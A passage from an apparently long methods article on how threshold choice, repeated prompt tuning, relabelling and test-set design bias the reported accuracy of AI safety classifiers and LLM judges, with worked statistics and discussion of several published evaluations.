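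The rule assumes that conversations are independent, but those generated from one template or scenario tend to get similar scores, so the relevant class size can be much smaller than the number of conversations. A threshold that happens to suit one template tends to classify all of its conversations correctly. The 1,200 conversations in the first version of CRA-Bench came from only 75 templates, so performance measured at a threshold chosen on them could be inflated far more than the number of conversations suggests.

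### When the rule is a target rate

Many developers of safety classifiers want a threshold that gives a fixed false-positive rate, such as 1%, rather than one that maximises J. The rate they report is still biased if they measure it on the same conversations they used to set the threshold.

Suppose the developer has n harmless conversations and accepts k false positives. The classifier flags only conversations that score above the threshold. To catch as many attacks as possible, the developer sets the threshold at the (k + 1)th highest harmless score, which is the lowest threshold that flags only k harmless conversations. The reported false-positive rate is then k/n.

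To find the true rate, replace each harmless score by the share of all harmless conversations from the same source that would score higher. If scores are continuous and conversations are independent, these shares behave like n random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true false-positive rate is the (k + 1)th smallest of them, which follows the distribution

Beta(k + 1, n − k), with mean (k + 1)/(n + 1).

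The mean has an intuitive explanation. The n random numbers divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n + 1 pieces of equal average length, and k + 1 of these pieces lie below the threshold's share. The bias is largest in small sets:

| Harmless conversations flagged | Reported rate | Expected true rate | 5% chance that the true rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 of 100 | 1% | 2.0% | 4.7% |
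| 10 of 1,000 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| 100 of 10,000 | 1% | 1.01% | 1.2% |

A developer with 100 harmless conversations who reports 1% should therefore expect 2% on new conversations of the same kind. This result depends on where the threshold lies between the two highest harmless scores. If the developer instead places it just below the highest score, the classifier still flags one conversation in 100, but the expected true rate is 0.99%. This removes the average bias but lowers sensitivity somewhat, and the true rate remains very uncertain.

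XSTest has 250 harmless prompts, so a threshold that keeps the false positive rate on them to 1% can flag at most two. The expected false positive rate on similar prompts would be 1.2%, and there would be a 5% chance that the true rate exceeded 2.5%.

The same formula gives the share of attacks missed when the developer sets a target sensitivity. Suppose the developer chooses the highest threshold that catches 90% of 50 attacks, missing five. The expected miss rate on new attacks is then 6/51, or 11.8%, so the expected sensitivity is 88.2%. There is a 5% chance that the true sensitivity is below about 80%.

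When a developer chooses the threshold to meet a target on one class, the result on the other class is unbiased, provided that the conversations in the two classes are independent. For example, a threshold set using only harmless conversations does not depend on the harmful ones, so the sensitivity measured on the harmful ones is a fair estimate for that threshold. Benign twins weaken this argument because each shares a scenario with a harmful conversation, so their scores may be correlated.

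A developer who needs to be confident of meeting the target can choose a stricter threshold. To be 95% sure that the true rate is at most 1%, they can accept at most four false positives in 1,000 harmless conversations, rather than ten. With fewer than 299 conversations, no threshold can give this confidence, because even one that flags none of them leaves more than a 5% chance that the true rate is above 1%.

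### A larger sample of the wrong conversations

The bias described so far comes from the limited size of the development set and shrinks as the set grows. A threshold can also fail because the new conversations come from a different population, and a larger development set does not fix that problem.

Sampling bias from choosing the threshold on the reported data explains almost none of the rise in the GradSafe detector's false-positive rate described in the previous section, from 8.7% on synthetic conversations to 90.9% on real chats. The threshold flagged 16 of the 183 harmless synthetic conversations. The Beta formula applies only loosely because the developers chose the threshold that gave the largest F1, but it gives an expected true rate of 9.2% on new synthetic conversations and a 5% chance that the true rate is above 13%. Even if the developers had used a million synthetic conversations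 of the same kind, they would have learned the synthetic rate almost exactly without learning the rate on real chats.

The statistical remedies below correct for a limited sample. They estimate how the classifier would perform on more conversations from the same source, so the developer still needs conversations from the intended users to find out whether the threshold suits them.

### Fixing the threshold in advance

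The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold before seeing any of the data used for the report. In the PHQ-9 study, the fixed cutoff of 8 gave almost unbiased results even in samples of 100. But the researchers already knew from the whole population that 8 was the best cutoff, and a developer wouldn't know this. A threshold fixed in advance gives a fair estimate of its error rates, but it may be a poor threshold. Many language-model judges default to a 50% probability of "unsafe", which lowered Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy by about 9 points in the tests by Barrios and Barrios.

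According to *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, a threshold fixed in advance can come from earlier studies, normal clinical practice, published guidelines or the manufacturer. Under PRIDASE, researchers should distinguish these thresholds from exploratory ones, chosen after data collection, and explain their choice.

*A tailored fit that doesn't fit all* (Arredondo Montero, 2025) reviews the problem of thresholds chosen on the reported data in medical studies. It reports that people who assess studies for bias often mistake the mere presence of a threshold for proof that the researchers had fixed it beforehand. A sentence such as "we used a threshold of 0.62" doesn't show when the developer chose it. An unusually precise number may even suggest that the developer searched for it, because few people would pick 0.62 without looking at scores.

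### Using separate data, or taking turns

A developer can also choose the threshold on one sample and measure the error rates on another. Sadhu and colleagues did this for their probe, and Barrios and Barrios did it when they tested how much accuracy a better threshold could recover. Using a separate sample removes over-reporting completely, because the conversations used to measure the error rates had no influence on the threshold. The chosen threshold may still be worse than the best one, but the measured error rates correctly include that loss.

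Splitting the data leaves a smaller sample for choosing the threshold and for testing it. In the earlier example with normal scores, suppose the developer has 200 conversations in each class. Choosing the threshold on half of them instead of all lowers its expected true J only from about 0.675 to 0.671. But the estimate of J from the other half has a standard error of about 0.05, compared with 0.04 if the threshold were already fixed and all 400 conversations could be used for testing.

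Cross-fitting makes fuller use of a small set. The developer divides the conversations into, for example, five parts, chooses a threshold on four of them and applies it to the fifth. The developer repeats this until each part has been left out once, so every conversation is classified with a threshold chosen without it. The developer then estimates the error rates from all these decisions together. As in any split, twins have to stay in the same part.

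The target-rate example shows why this works. With 100 harmless conversations, the developer can leave out one, set the threshold at the second-highest score of the other 99, and check whether the classifier flags the one left out. Repeating this for all 100 always gives two flags, for the conversations with the highest and second-highest scores. The estimate is 2%, which matches the expected true rate. Setting the threshold once on all 100 and counting the flags among those same conversations gives 1%.

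Cross-fitting evaluates the rule for choosing thresholds, not a single threshold. The developer normally sets the final threshold on all the data afterwards, and that threshold's error rates may be better or worse than the average. Five-part cross-fitting also gives a slightly pessimistic estimate, because each threshold is chosen on 80% of the conversations. In the example with 100 normally distributed scores in each class, this lowers the estimate of J by only about 0.002.

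### Smoothing the scores

Choosing the threshold with the largest J favors random bumps in the estimated ROC curve, and smoothing the curve reduces this effect. A developer can fit a normal distribution to each class's scores and calculate the threshold from the two fitted curves. If the spreads are equal, the threshold with the largest J is halfway between the two means, and no single conversation can move it far. Kernel smoothing instead replaces each score with a small bell-shaped curve and adds the curves up, so it doesn't require the scores in each class to follow a normal distribution.

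*Estimation of the Youden Index and its associated cutoff point* compared four methods in simulations: assuming normal distributions, transforming the scores to look normal, kernel smoothing, and using the raw data directly. Kernel smoothing was generally among the best methods for estimating J, and using the raw data directly, as most researchers do, gave the worst results overall. Leeflang and colleagues also found less bias with smoother methods, but these methods did worse when their assumptions about the scores were wrong.

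Safety classifier scores often violate such assumptions. A language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe" may put nearly all its probabilities close to 0 or 1, where a normal curve fits badly. The difference between the model's raw values for the two words can be easier to smooth. But if a contrast set combines blatant attacks with disguised ones, its harmful scores may have two separate peaks, and a single normal curve would be centered between them, where few scores lie. The developer should plot the scores before trusting a fitted threshold.

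### Subtracting the optimism

Bootstrap correction uses all the data to choose the threshold and estimates the optimism separately. The developer draws a new set of the same size from the development set, with replacement, so some conversations appear more than once and others not at all. The developer then chooses the best threshold on this resample and calculates its J on both the resample and the original set. The J on the resample minus the J on the original set estimates the optimism, because the original set stands in for new data. The developer repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and subtracts the average difference from the reported J. If the reported J is 0.72 and the average difference is 0.05, the corrected J is 0.67.

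The correction is only approximate. Most conversations in the original set also appear in the resample, so the two are less independent than a development set and new data. A small change in the data can also move the best threshold a long way, which makes it harder to bootstrap than an average. For contrast sets, the developer has to resample whole scenarios, or the set will look more varied than it is. Levis and colleagues recommend considering both smoothing and the bootstrap, but say both need more testing for mental-health questionnaires. If the developer can get a separate sample, its result will depend on fewer assumptions than the bootstrap's.

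Searching for a threshold also invalidates ordinary significance tests. *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* searched for the level of a gene's activity that best divided brain cancer patients into groups with different survival. Correcting for the search raised p from 0.0041 to 0.094 in one set of patients and from 0.0295 to 0.498 in another. The best divisions in the three sets of patients also differed in whether high activity was linked to better or worse survival, and an analysis without a cutoff found no association. A developer who wants to know whether a score contains any information about harm can test its AUROC instead.

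### Publishing every threshold

Levis and colleagues recommend that researchers report accuracy at every possible cutoff, not only the best one or those near it. If each study publishes results for only the cutoff that worked best in its own sample, combining the studies gives biased estimates of accuracy. Earlier research on depression questionnaires found that such selective reporting makes sensitivity look too low at cutoffs below the standard one and too high at cutoffs above it. Arredondo Montero likewise recommends full results across thresholds, as one of five safeguards that also include validation on independent data and a clear statement of whether the researchers fixed the threshold in advance.

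For a safety classifier, a full table lets an operator look up the error rates at a threshold chosen for other reasons, such as the number of flags its reviewers can handle. Each row gives unbiased estimates of the error rates at its threshold, if the developer made no other choices on the data. An operator who picks the row with the largest J and expects that result will reintroduce the bias.

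## Repeated tuning of prompts, models and labels on one set

A developer chooses more than the threshold while looking at results. The developer also chooses the wording of a judge's prompt, the language model that runs it, the features that a probe reads, and the rule that combines the scores for single turns into one score for the conversation. Other choices are which conversations to drop as faulty, how to settle disputed labels, and which measure to report as the main result. The previous section's argument about thresholds applies to each of these choices.

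AUROC uses no threshold, but selection can still bias it. The measured AUROC of a scoring method fixed in advance is an unbiased estimate. If a developer compares several scoring methods and keeps the one with the highest AUROC, that figure is too high on average, just like the largest J among many thresholds. The gradient study reports the AUROC of all three of its scoring methods, so readers can see how many were compared.

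### The best of ten equal variants

Suppose a developer writes ten versions of a judge's prompt and tests them all on the same 100 conversations. Every version has a true accuracy of 0.80, so each measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04. If the versions make their errors independently, the expected accuracy of the best one is

E[max] = (1/n) Σ (1 − F(x)^k), summed over x = 0, …, n − 1,

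where k is the number of versions, n the number of conversations, and F(x) the binomial probability that one version gets at most x conversations right. F(x)^k is the probability that all k versions get at most x right, so each term of the sum is the probability that the best one gets more than x right. Here the formula gives 0.860.

A normal approximation is easier to use and also allows for correlated errors:

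E[max] ≈ p + m_k × √(1 − ρ) × √(p(1 − p)/n).

In this formula, p is the true accuracy, ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two versions, and m_k is the expected largest value among k independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The value of m_k is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. For ten versions with independent errors, the result is 0.80 + 1.54 × 0.04 = 0.862. With a correlation of 0.75, the excess over the true accuracy halves and the result is 0.831.

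Correlated errors reduce the bias from choosing the best of the ten versions. An easy sample raises all ten accuracies together, and choosing among the versions adds nothing to that shared increase. At a correlation of 0.75, two versions are both right or both wrong on 92 of the 100 conversations, compared with 68 if their errors are independent.

The table gives the expected excess in percentage points for a true accuracy of 0.80:

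| Variants tried | 100 conversations, independent errors | 100 conversations, correlation 0.75 | 1,000 conversations, correlation 0.75 | 50,000 conversations, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 1.4 | 0.20 |

Five prompts, two models and five ways of combining turn scores are enough to make fifty variants. The same multipliers apply to AUROC. With 50 harmful and 50 harmless conversations, the measured AUROC of a scoring method has a standard error of about 0.04 if its true AUROC is 0.85. If ten methods all have that true AUROC, the highest measured value would average about 0.91 with independent errors, and about 0.88 if the errors have a correlation of 0.75.

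In these examples the whole excess is optimism, because no variant is really better than another. When variants do differ, part of the winner's lead is real, so trying several is still worthwhile, but the developer can't use the winning figure as an estimate of accuracy.

Real classifiers make correlated errors. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard test with 50,000 photographs. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the photographs, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6. The errors of ten prompts for one language model may well be more correlated than that.

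### A prompt chosen from ten

In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) chose a judge's prompt in much this way. Their browser tool warns people when a chatbot's reply shows a problem such as flattery or overconfidence. They ran ten candidate prompts, all with gpt-5-mini, on 100 short conversations that one of the researchers had labelled. Half the conversations came from public collections of real chats, a quarter from the team's own testing and a quarter from a language model.

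Accuracy at detecting whether a conversation had any problem ranged from 51.1% to 76.3%. A different prompt scored best on each of the three reported measures: this accuracy, the share of conversations with exactly the right categories, and F1 over the categories. The researchers chose the prompt with the best F1, which was also the shortest. They point out that its accuracy of 75.0% was higher than an independent human annotator's 71.0%.

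That comparison is weak evidence that the prompt outperforms a person. A four-point difference on 100 conversations is no larger than its standard error, and the prompt was one of ten candidates while the annotator had a single try. The set can be used to rule out the worst prompt but hardly to rank the other nine. Their accuracies have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which sampling alone would produce if all nine were equally accurate and their errors had a correlation of about 0.7.

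Elangovan and colleagues excluded invalid outputs when calculating accuracy, which also affected the ranking. The published percentages imply that the prompt with the highest accuracy was right on 74 of 97 conversations with valid outputs, while the chosen prompt was right on 75 of 100. If invalid outputs counted as errors, the chosen prompt would lead by one conversation.

Some test conversations may have influenced the prompt before the comparison began, because the researchers added rules to it when internal testing exposed weaknesses, and a quarter of the set came from internal testing. The 75% was measured with gpt-5-mini, but by default the tool sends ChatGPT conversations to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 36 of the 45 people in the field study used only ChatGPT. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the warnings were for most participants. These problems don't undermine the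 study's main purpose, which was to learn how people respond to such warnings.

### Changing the test along with the classifier

Developers who generate their own conversations can also change the test. Typically, the developer reads the classifier's errors and revises the prompt. Some errors seem to come from wrong labels or unnatural conversations, so the developer corrects the labels, rewrites the conversations or generates new ones. After a few rounds, the set fits the classifier, even if each change seemed reasonable.

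Correcting labels only where the classifier disagrees with them is enough to bias its measured accuracy. Suppose that 20 of 200 labels are wrong and that the classifier's true accuracy is 80%, both on those 20 conversations and on the other 180. It disagrees with 16 of the wrong labels and agrees with the other four. It also agrees with 144 of the 180 correct labels, so its measured accuracy is 148/200, or 74%.

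The developer now reviews the 52 apparent errors and corrects the 16 wrong labels among them. Accuracy rises to 164/200, or 82%. It would be 80% if the developer had reviewed every conversation, because they would also have corrected the four wrong labels that agree with the classifier. If the developer also changes the correct labels to match the classifier on a quarter of its 36 real errors, accuracy reaches 86.5%, still without any change to the classifier.

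Regenerating conversations can have an even larger effect. Suppose a classifier gets 160 of 200 conversations right, and the developer discards 20 of the 40 misclassified conversations as unrealistic. If the replacements come from the same generator, the classifier will get about 16 of them right, and measured accuracy will rise from 80% to 88%.

The prompts for the generator and the judge can also become more similar. In the tracking example, the judge might miss cases in which parents secretly track an adult child. The developer adds a rule about this to the judge's prompt and prompts the generator for more such cases, perhaps by pasting in the same rule. The new conversations then illustrate the rule in almost the same words, so the judge detects them more easily than it would a real parent's messages.

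The cycle can also make a set too hard if the developer keeps adding conversations that the current classifier misses. To know whether the set has become easier or harder, the developer needs a record of what changed and why.

### One model family in every role

Developers sometimes use models from one family to write the conversations, label them and judge them. A classifier that shares the labeller's mistakes gets a higher score, and the gain can be large. Suppose the labelling model is wrong about 10% of conversations and a classifier's true accuracy is 80%. If their errors are independent, the classifier agrees with 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the labels. If the classifier makes every mistake the labeller makes, it agrees with 90%. Two equally accurate classifiers could therefore score 16 points apart because one is related to the labeller.

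Omissions are harder to notice than shared mistakes. If a model family doesn't treat some form of manipulation as harmful, the writer may never produce it as an example of harm, the labeller will label it harmless when it does occur, and the judge won't flag it, so no error appears in the results.

Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, varied the three models in their tool, SimpleAudit: an auditor that plays the user, a target that answers, and a judge that rates how badly the target behaved. For each role, they calculated partial eta-squared, which is the share of the variation in scores that the role explains once the effects of the other two are set aside. It was 0.52 for the target, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. The auditor and judge therefore substantially influenced a score that was supposed to describe the target.

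Ratings also varied with the judge's size. Of the cases that a GPT-5 judge had rated "high" or "critical", the smallest judge rated 44% "low" or "pass". Two larger local judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 did so for 4% when it rated the cases again. These figures measure agreement with GPT-5, which may be wrong. They also don't isolate the effect of a shared model family, because all the local models were versions of Qwen3.5.

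Gautam and colleagues treat any change of auditor or judge as creating a new instrument, whose scores are not directly comparable with the old ones. A developer who switches the model that plays the user halfway through a project should treat that change the same way. Using different model families for different roles is a sensible precaution, and *Safety Nudges* does this by default by sending a chatbot's replies to a model from another company. However, this may not remove shared errors. The image classifiers in the ImageNet comparison varied in design but still tended to fail on the same photographs.

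### Evidence that reuse does harm

*On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (Cawley and Talbot, 2010) shows that even a little tuning can bias a result. Cawley and Talbot tuned two settings of a simple classifier on thirteen datasets, using two procedures. In the first, they chose the settings once on all the data and then estimated the error rate by ten-part cross-validation. In the second, they chose the settings again for each part, without using the cases held out for testing. The first procedure gave a lower error rate on every dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. Differences between competing classifiers were often no larger than this.

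Tuning more settings could make the classifier itself worse. Cawley and Talbot compared a version with one setting for all input features to a version with a separate setting for each. The second can reproduce the first exactly, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. But on a heart-disease dataset its test error was 22.8%, compared with 16.7% for the simpler version, even though it scored better on the tuning criterion. A judge's prompt with thirty special rules, each added to fix an error in the development set, could fail in the same way.

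Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give an extreme case in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 features and a label at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They used 10,000 cases for training and another 10,000 as a holdout. They kept features whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was at least one standard error from zero in both. A classifier that combined 500 of these features was over 63% accurate on the holdout.

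The holdout had only helped to select individual features, but the small biases added up. A feature that passes this check has an average correlation of about 1.5 standard errors in the holdout, or 0.015. The sum of 500 such features has a mean of 7.6 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of √500 = 22.4, so it has the right sign with probability Φ(7.6/22.4) = 0.63.

The effect depends on the ratio of selected features to cases. With 200 conversations, ten useless features selected in the same way from about 200 candidates would also give 63%. Combining choices is therefore more dangerous than picking the single best option. According to Mania and colleagues, the possible error grows like √(log k/n) for k models fixed in advance, but can grow like √(k/n) when each choice builds on earlier results. A developer who keeps every prompt rule that raised accuracy on the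 development set is combining choices in this way.

Dwork and colleagues also proposed a remedy, called Thresholdout, which limits what an analyst can learn from the holdout. If a result on the training data is close to the result on the holdout, the analyst sees only the training result. Otherwise the analyst sees the holdout result with random noise added. This prevented the false 63% in their experiment, where "close" meant within about 4 points. With 100 conversations, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 4 points, so a developer would learn little from the method about small differences between prompts.

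### Evidence that large test sets survive it

Researchers have tested thousands of image classifiers on the same public data, and this reuse seems to have done little damage. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new sets was 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

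Overfitting to the old test sets doesn't explain the pattern of accuracy losses. Newer classifiers had more opportunity to adapt to those sets, so they should have lost the most, but they lost less than older ones, and the ranking of the classifiers hardly changed. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate photographs, they recovered the original ImageNet accuracies almost exactly.

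Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, avoided this complication by studying 120 competitions on Kaggle. Kaggle usually splits a test set at random into a public part, on which competitors see their score after every submission, and a private part, which is used to pick the winner. Scores on the two parts agreed well in most competitions, including some scored by AUROC. Even among the best submissions, any overfitting was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

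These studies are good evidence that reuse alone doesn't ruin a large test set, but a set of a few hundred generated conversations is different, mainly because it is much smaller. By the formula above, choosing the best of fifty variants with correlated errors inflates its score by about 0.2 points with 50,000 cases and 4.5 points with 100. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet is large enough to measure more than 250,000 classifiers, fixed in advance, to within one point with 95% confidence. With 200 conversations, the 95% margin of error for one classifier with 80% accuracy is between 5 and 6 points. The effective size is even smaller if conversations share templates or scenarios.

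The Kaggle study contains a hint of this. Roelofs and colleagues traced the unusually large gaps in several competitions to public and private parts that differed in kind, or to very small test sets. Two of the small test sets had 500 and 418 cases in total. Part of those gaps may be ordinary sampling error, since one of the private parts had only 100 cases.

The developer of a synthetic set can read the classifier's errors one by one and relabel, drop or rewrite cases. Kaggle competitors could do neither, because they saw the test cases without labels and couldn't change them. ImageNet's photographs likewise stayed the same while the classifiers changed. The studies therefore measured the effect of adapting classifiers to a fixed test, and they don't estimate the effect of adapting the test as well.

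## What a held-out test requires

The biases in the last two sections have one cause: the conversations that measured the classifier had already influenced it. A held-out test avoids this if the developer works in the right order:

1. Write down the definition of the harm, including exceptions and borderline cases.
2. Split the data into a development set and a test set.
3. Make every choice using the development set alone.
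4. Freeze the classifier and its threshold.
5. Score the test set once.
6. Report what happened to every test case.

The definition comes first because a developer who settles it later can relabel errors as correct answers. Suppose the classifier in the tracking example misses eight conversations in which parents secretly track an adult child. If the developer decides only then that such cases are harmless, all eight misses count as correct. That judgment may be right, but the developer has to make it before seeing any scores.

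The developer should freeze everything that can change a decision, including the weights, the threshold, the judge's prompt, its sampling settings, the rule for combining turns, the length at which the program cuts off conversations, and the treatment of unreadable answers. A judge that runs on another company's servers is hard to freeze completely, because the company may update or withdraw the model. The developer should record the exact version and date and save the raw outputs. Even a frozen judge can give different answers to the same conversation if it uses random sampling. If a judge labels a conversation unsafe 70% of the time, the majority vote of three independent runs will be "unsafe" about 78% of the time.

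Scoring the test set once means not changing the classifier in response to a test result. A developer can still restart a run that crashed halfway. But if the developer changes the threshold or revises the prompt because of a poor result, the test set has become development data, and the revised classifier needs new test conversations. A developer who expects several rounds can prepare several test sets at the start and use one for each round.

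### Keeping related conversations together

A test case is new only if the development data contain nothing closely related to it. Randomly assigning individual conversations to the development and test sets rarely achieves this. If each template produced ten conversations and a random 80% of all conversations go into the development set, the chance that a test conversation's nine siblings from the same template all stay out of that set is about 0.2⁹, or one in two million. The test then measures how well the classifier recognises familiar templates, as happened with the first version of CRA-Bench.

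Splitting a pair between the training and test sets can make a classifier look worse than it is. A harmful test conversation whose benign twin is in the training data closely resembles a training example with the opposite label, so a classifier that copied the label of the most similar training conversation would get it wrong. Relatives with the same label tend to make the result too good instead. The ranking and labelling rates for pairs also require both members to be in the test set.

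The developer should therefore keep each group of related examples on one side of the split. A group contains everything with a common origin, such as both twins in a contrast pair, all paraphrases of a template, all variants of a source dialogue, and different chatbots' replies to the same prompt. If one conversation shares a scenario with a second, and the second shares a template with a third, all three belong in the same group.

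If a set combines every scenario with every template, this rule would put all the conversations in one group. The developer then has to hold out some scenarios and some templates, and discard any conversation that pairs a held-out scenario with a development template, or the reverse. For example, 20 scenarios and 20 templates give 400 conversations. Holding out five of each leaves 25 conversations for testing and 225 for development, with 150 discarded.

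### Nested cross-validation for small sets

If there are few scenarios, a separate test set may be too small to estimate performance precisely. Nested cross-validation tests on every scenario, scoring each one with a classifier developed without it. It extends the cross-fitting described earlier from thresholds to every development choice that can be automated.

Suppose a developer has 200 scenarios and wants to choose among ten settings for an activation probe. The developer divides the scenarios into five outer parts of 40, sets one part aside, and divides the other 160 scenarios into four inner parts. For each setting, the developer trains a probe on three inner parts and scores the fourth, and repeats this until each inner part has been left out once. The developer uses these scores to choose the best setting and its threshold, trains a new probe with that setting on all 160 scenarios,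 and applies the probe and threshold to the 40 set aside. Once the developer has done this for all five outer parts, every scenario has a decision from a probe and a threshold that it did not influence. This takes 5 × (10 × 4 + 1) = 205 training runs.

The second of Cawley and Talbot's two procedures, which gave the higher error rates, was a form of nested cross-validation. In the earlier example of ten equally accurate prompts, the best one had an expected accuracy of 86% on the 100 conversations used to choose it. Nested cross-validation would give 80% on average, the prompts' true accuracy. Prompts need no training, so the developer can run all ten on every conversation once and repeat only the choice of prompt for each split.

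As with cross-fitting, the result measures the procedure rather than the final classifier, which may use a setting that none of the five rounds selected. If the rounds select very different settings, the choice is unstable and the estimate doesn't reliably predict the final classifier's performance. Any two rounds also share 120 of their 160 development scenarios, so the five results are not independent and the spread between them can understate the uncertainty.

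The main limitation is that a program can repeat only the choices it made itself. A developer who has rewritten the judge's prompt after reading the errors on all 200 scenarios cannot redo that work in each round as if they had never seen the 40 held-out scenarios. A prompt refined by hand therefore still needs a test set that its writer has never read.

### What is new in the test

A held-out test supports different claims depending on how its conversations differ from the development data. The table puts the kinds of test roughly in order of that difference:

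| New in the test | What a good result supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios, from the same generator | The classifier has learned more than the particular scenarios it was developed on | Whether it relies on the generator's style or templates |
| The generator | It does not depend on one generator's habits | Habits that the generators share |
| The kind of harm | It can recognise some harms that were absent from development | Other new harms |
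| Human authors | It can handle the wording of the people who took part | How people write when nobody has asked them to produce test cases |
| Real traffic | Its error rates for that service in that period | Other services and later periods |

A test may be new in some respects but not others. For instance, if it covers a new kind of harm but its examples come from the same generator used during development, they still have that generator's style.

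In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained five detectors of AI-made art with pictures from older image generators and tested them on 10,000 pictures from a newer one, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The detectors mistook many of the new pictures for human work but still wrongly flagged few human pictures. At a fixed threshold, a detector's sensitivity can thus fall while its false-positive rate stays the same, and a developer who watches only false positives would not notice the drop.

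The art test probably exaggerates the danger for safety classifiers, because an art detector is supposed to recognise traces of the generator, while a safety classifier should ignore them. Its design is still worth copying. Thakur and colleagues turned held-out human artworks into written descriptions and gave these to the new generator, so the subjects stayed similar. A safety classifier's developer can likewise reserve some scenarios and have both the old and the new generator write conversations for them. Any difference in the results is then more likely to come from the generators than from the subjects.

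Testing on one new generator gives only one example of how a classifier performs on new generators. Suppose its sensitivity is 90%, 85% and 60% on conversations from three new generators. With thousands of conversations from each, the average of 78% would have a very narrow confidence interval, but that interval would be almost useless for predicting the result on a fourth generator. The three separate results are more informative because they show how much sensitivity varies between generators.

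### Microsoft's test of eight risk factors

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft followed most of the six steps. They built detectors for eight chatbot behaviours that may contribute to psychological harm. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, human experience, a body or emotions. In the other four, it encourages attachment to itself, presents itself as a replacement for human relationships, promises unconditional agreement, or helps to violate someone's privacy. The researchers label behaviours rather than harm because harm depends on the user and may develop over many conversations.

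They fixed the eight definitions before developing any detector. From each definition, an open-source tool called ASSERT produced 20 subcategories, 700 single questions and 300 scenarios of up to six turns. Three chatbots responded to these, giving 47,062 usable replies. A language model then judged every reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority vote became the label. A GPT-5.4 model judged seven behaviours. It did not reliably return judgments about privacy violations, so a DeepSeek model judged those. This gave 373,873 labels, of which 2.7% were positive.

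The researchers split the data by question or scenario, keeping all replies to the same one together. A single question could produce three replies, and a six-turn scenario up to 18, so a random split by reply would have put closely related replies in both parts. The researchers used 90% of the machine-labelled data for training and 10% for choosing settings. One person also labelled 644 replies for some or all of the behaviours, which gave 2,959 human labels. The researchers set the thresholds on 70% of these replies and kept the other 30%, about 193, for the final test.

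The study compared four detectors. The first two, a linear model and a small neural network, read an embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the reply's text. The third was the language-model judge that had produced the training labels. The fourth was a cascade that sends a reply to the judge only if the linear model flags it, and counts it as positive only if the judge agrees.

For the linear model and the neural network, each used alone, the researchers chose the threshold with the highest F1 for each behaviour. For the cascade's first stage, they chose the highest threshold that caught at least 90% of the positives. They also fitted an S-shaped curve to turn each trained model's scores into probabilities, and checked it by five-fold cross-fitting that kept each group in a single fold. The curve preserves the order of the scores, so it does not affect which replies the best threshold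 flags.

The results on the held-out replies are macro averages, calculated for each behaviour separately and then averaged over the eight:

| Detector | Precision | Sensitivity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.763 | 0.742 | 0.744 |
| Neural network | 0.796 | 0.709 | 0.708 |
| Judge | 0.801 | 0.779 | 0.771 |
| Cascade | 0.860 | 0.761 | 0.791 |

The cascade can only remove flags from the judge's results, so it cannot be more sensitive than the judge. Screening with the linear model lowered sensitivity by 1.8 points, raised precision by 5.9 points and avoided 73% of the judge calls. The linear model can correct the judge despite being trained on its labels, probably because training on thousands of labels averages out the judge's random mistakes. The linear model would also learn any systematic mistakes, so the cascade cannot correct those.

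### What the Microsoft result leaves open

The researchers chose the thresholds using separate replies, so the results do not have the threshold bias described earlier. But the test replies came from the same tool and the same three chatbots as the training data, so this is the first kind of test in the list above. The researchers also ran the detectors on outside conversations, which were not fully labeled.

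The judge agreed with the annotator on 92.4% of the labels overall, and agreement on individual behaviours ranged from 83.1% to 98.9%. Because there was only one annotator, we can't tell how many disagreements were the annotator's mistakes, or how often two people would have agreed. The annotator and the judge also used the same definitions. Their agreement shows that the definitions can be applied fairly consistently, but a behaviour missing from the definitions would be missing from both sets of labels.

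The way the researchers chose replies for human labelling may have inflated the judge's measured sensitivity. Positives were rare, so they balanced the classes, presumably using the judge's labels, instead of sampling at random. Suppose the judge labels 270 of 10,000 replies positive, 243 of them correctly, and misses 97 positives among the other 9,730. Its sensitivity is 243/340, or 71%. A balanced sample of 100 replies from each group would contain about 90 true positives and one missed positive, giving a sensitivity of 99%. Precision is 90% in both calculations because it depends only on the replies labelled positive.

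Weighting each sampled reply by the number of replies it represents brings the estimate back to 71%, but the estimate then depends heavily on that one missed case. This example shows the direction of the bias but not its size, because the actual sampling was more complicated. The judge's sensitivity on the full collection is probably lower than 0.779, and the other detectors' sensitivities may also be overestimated.

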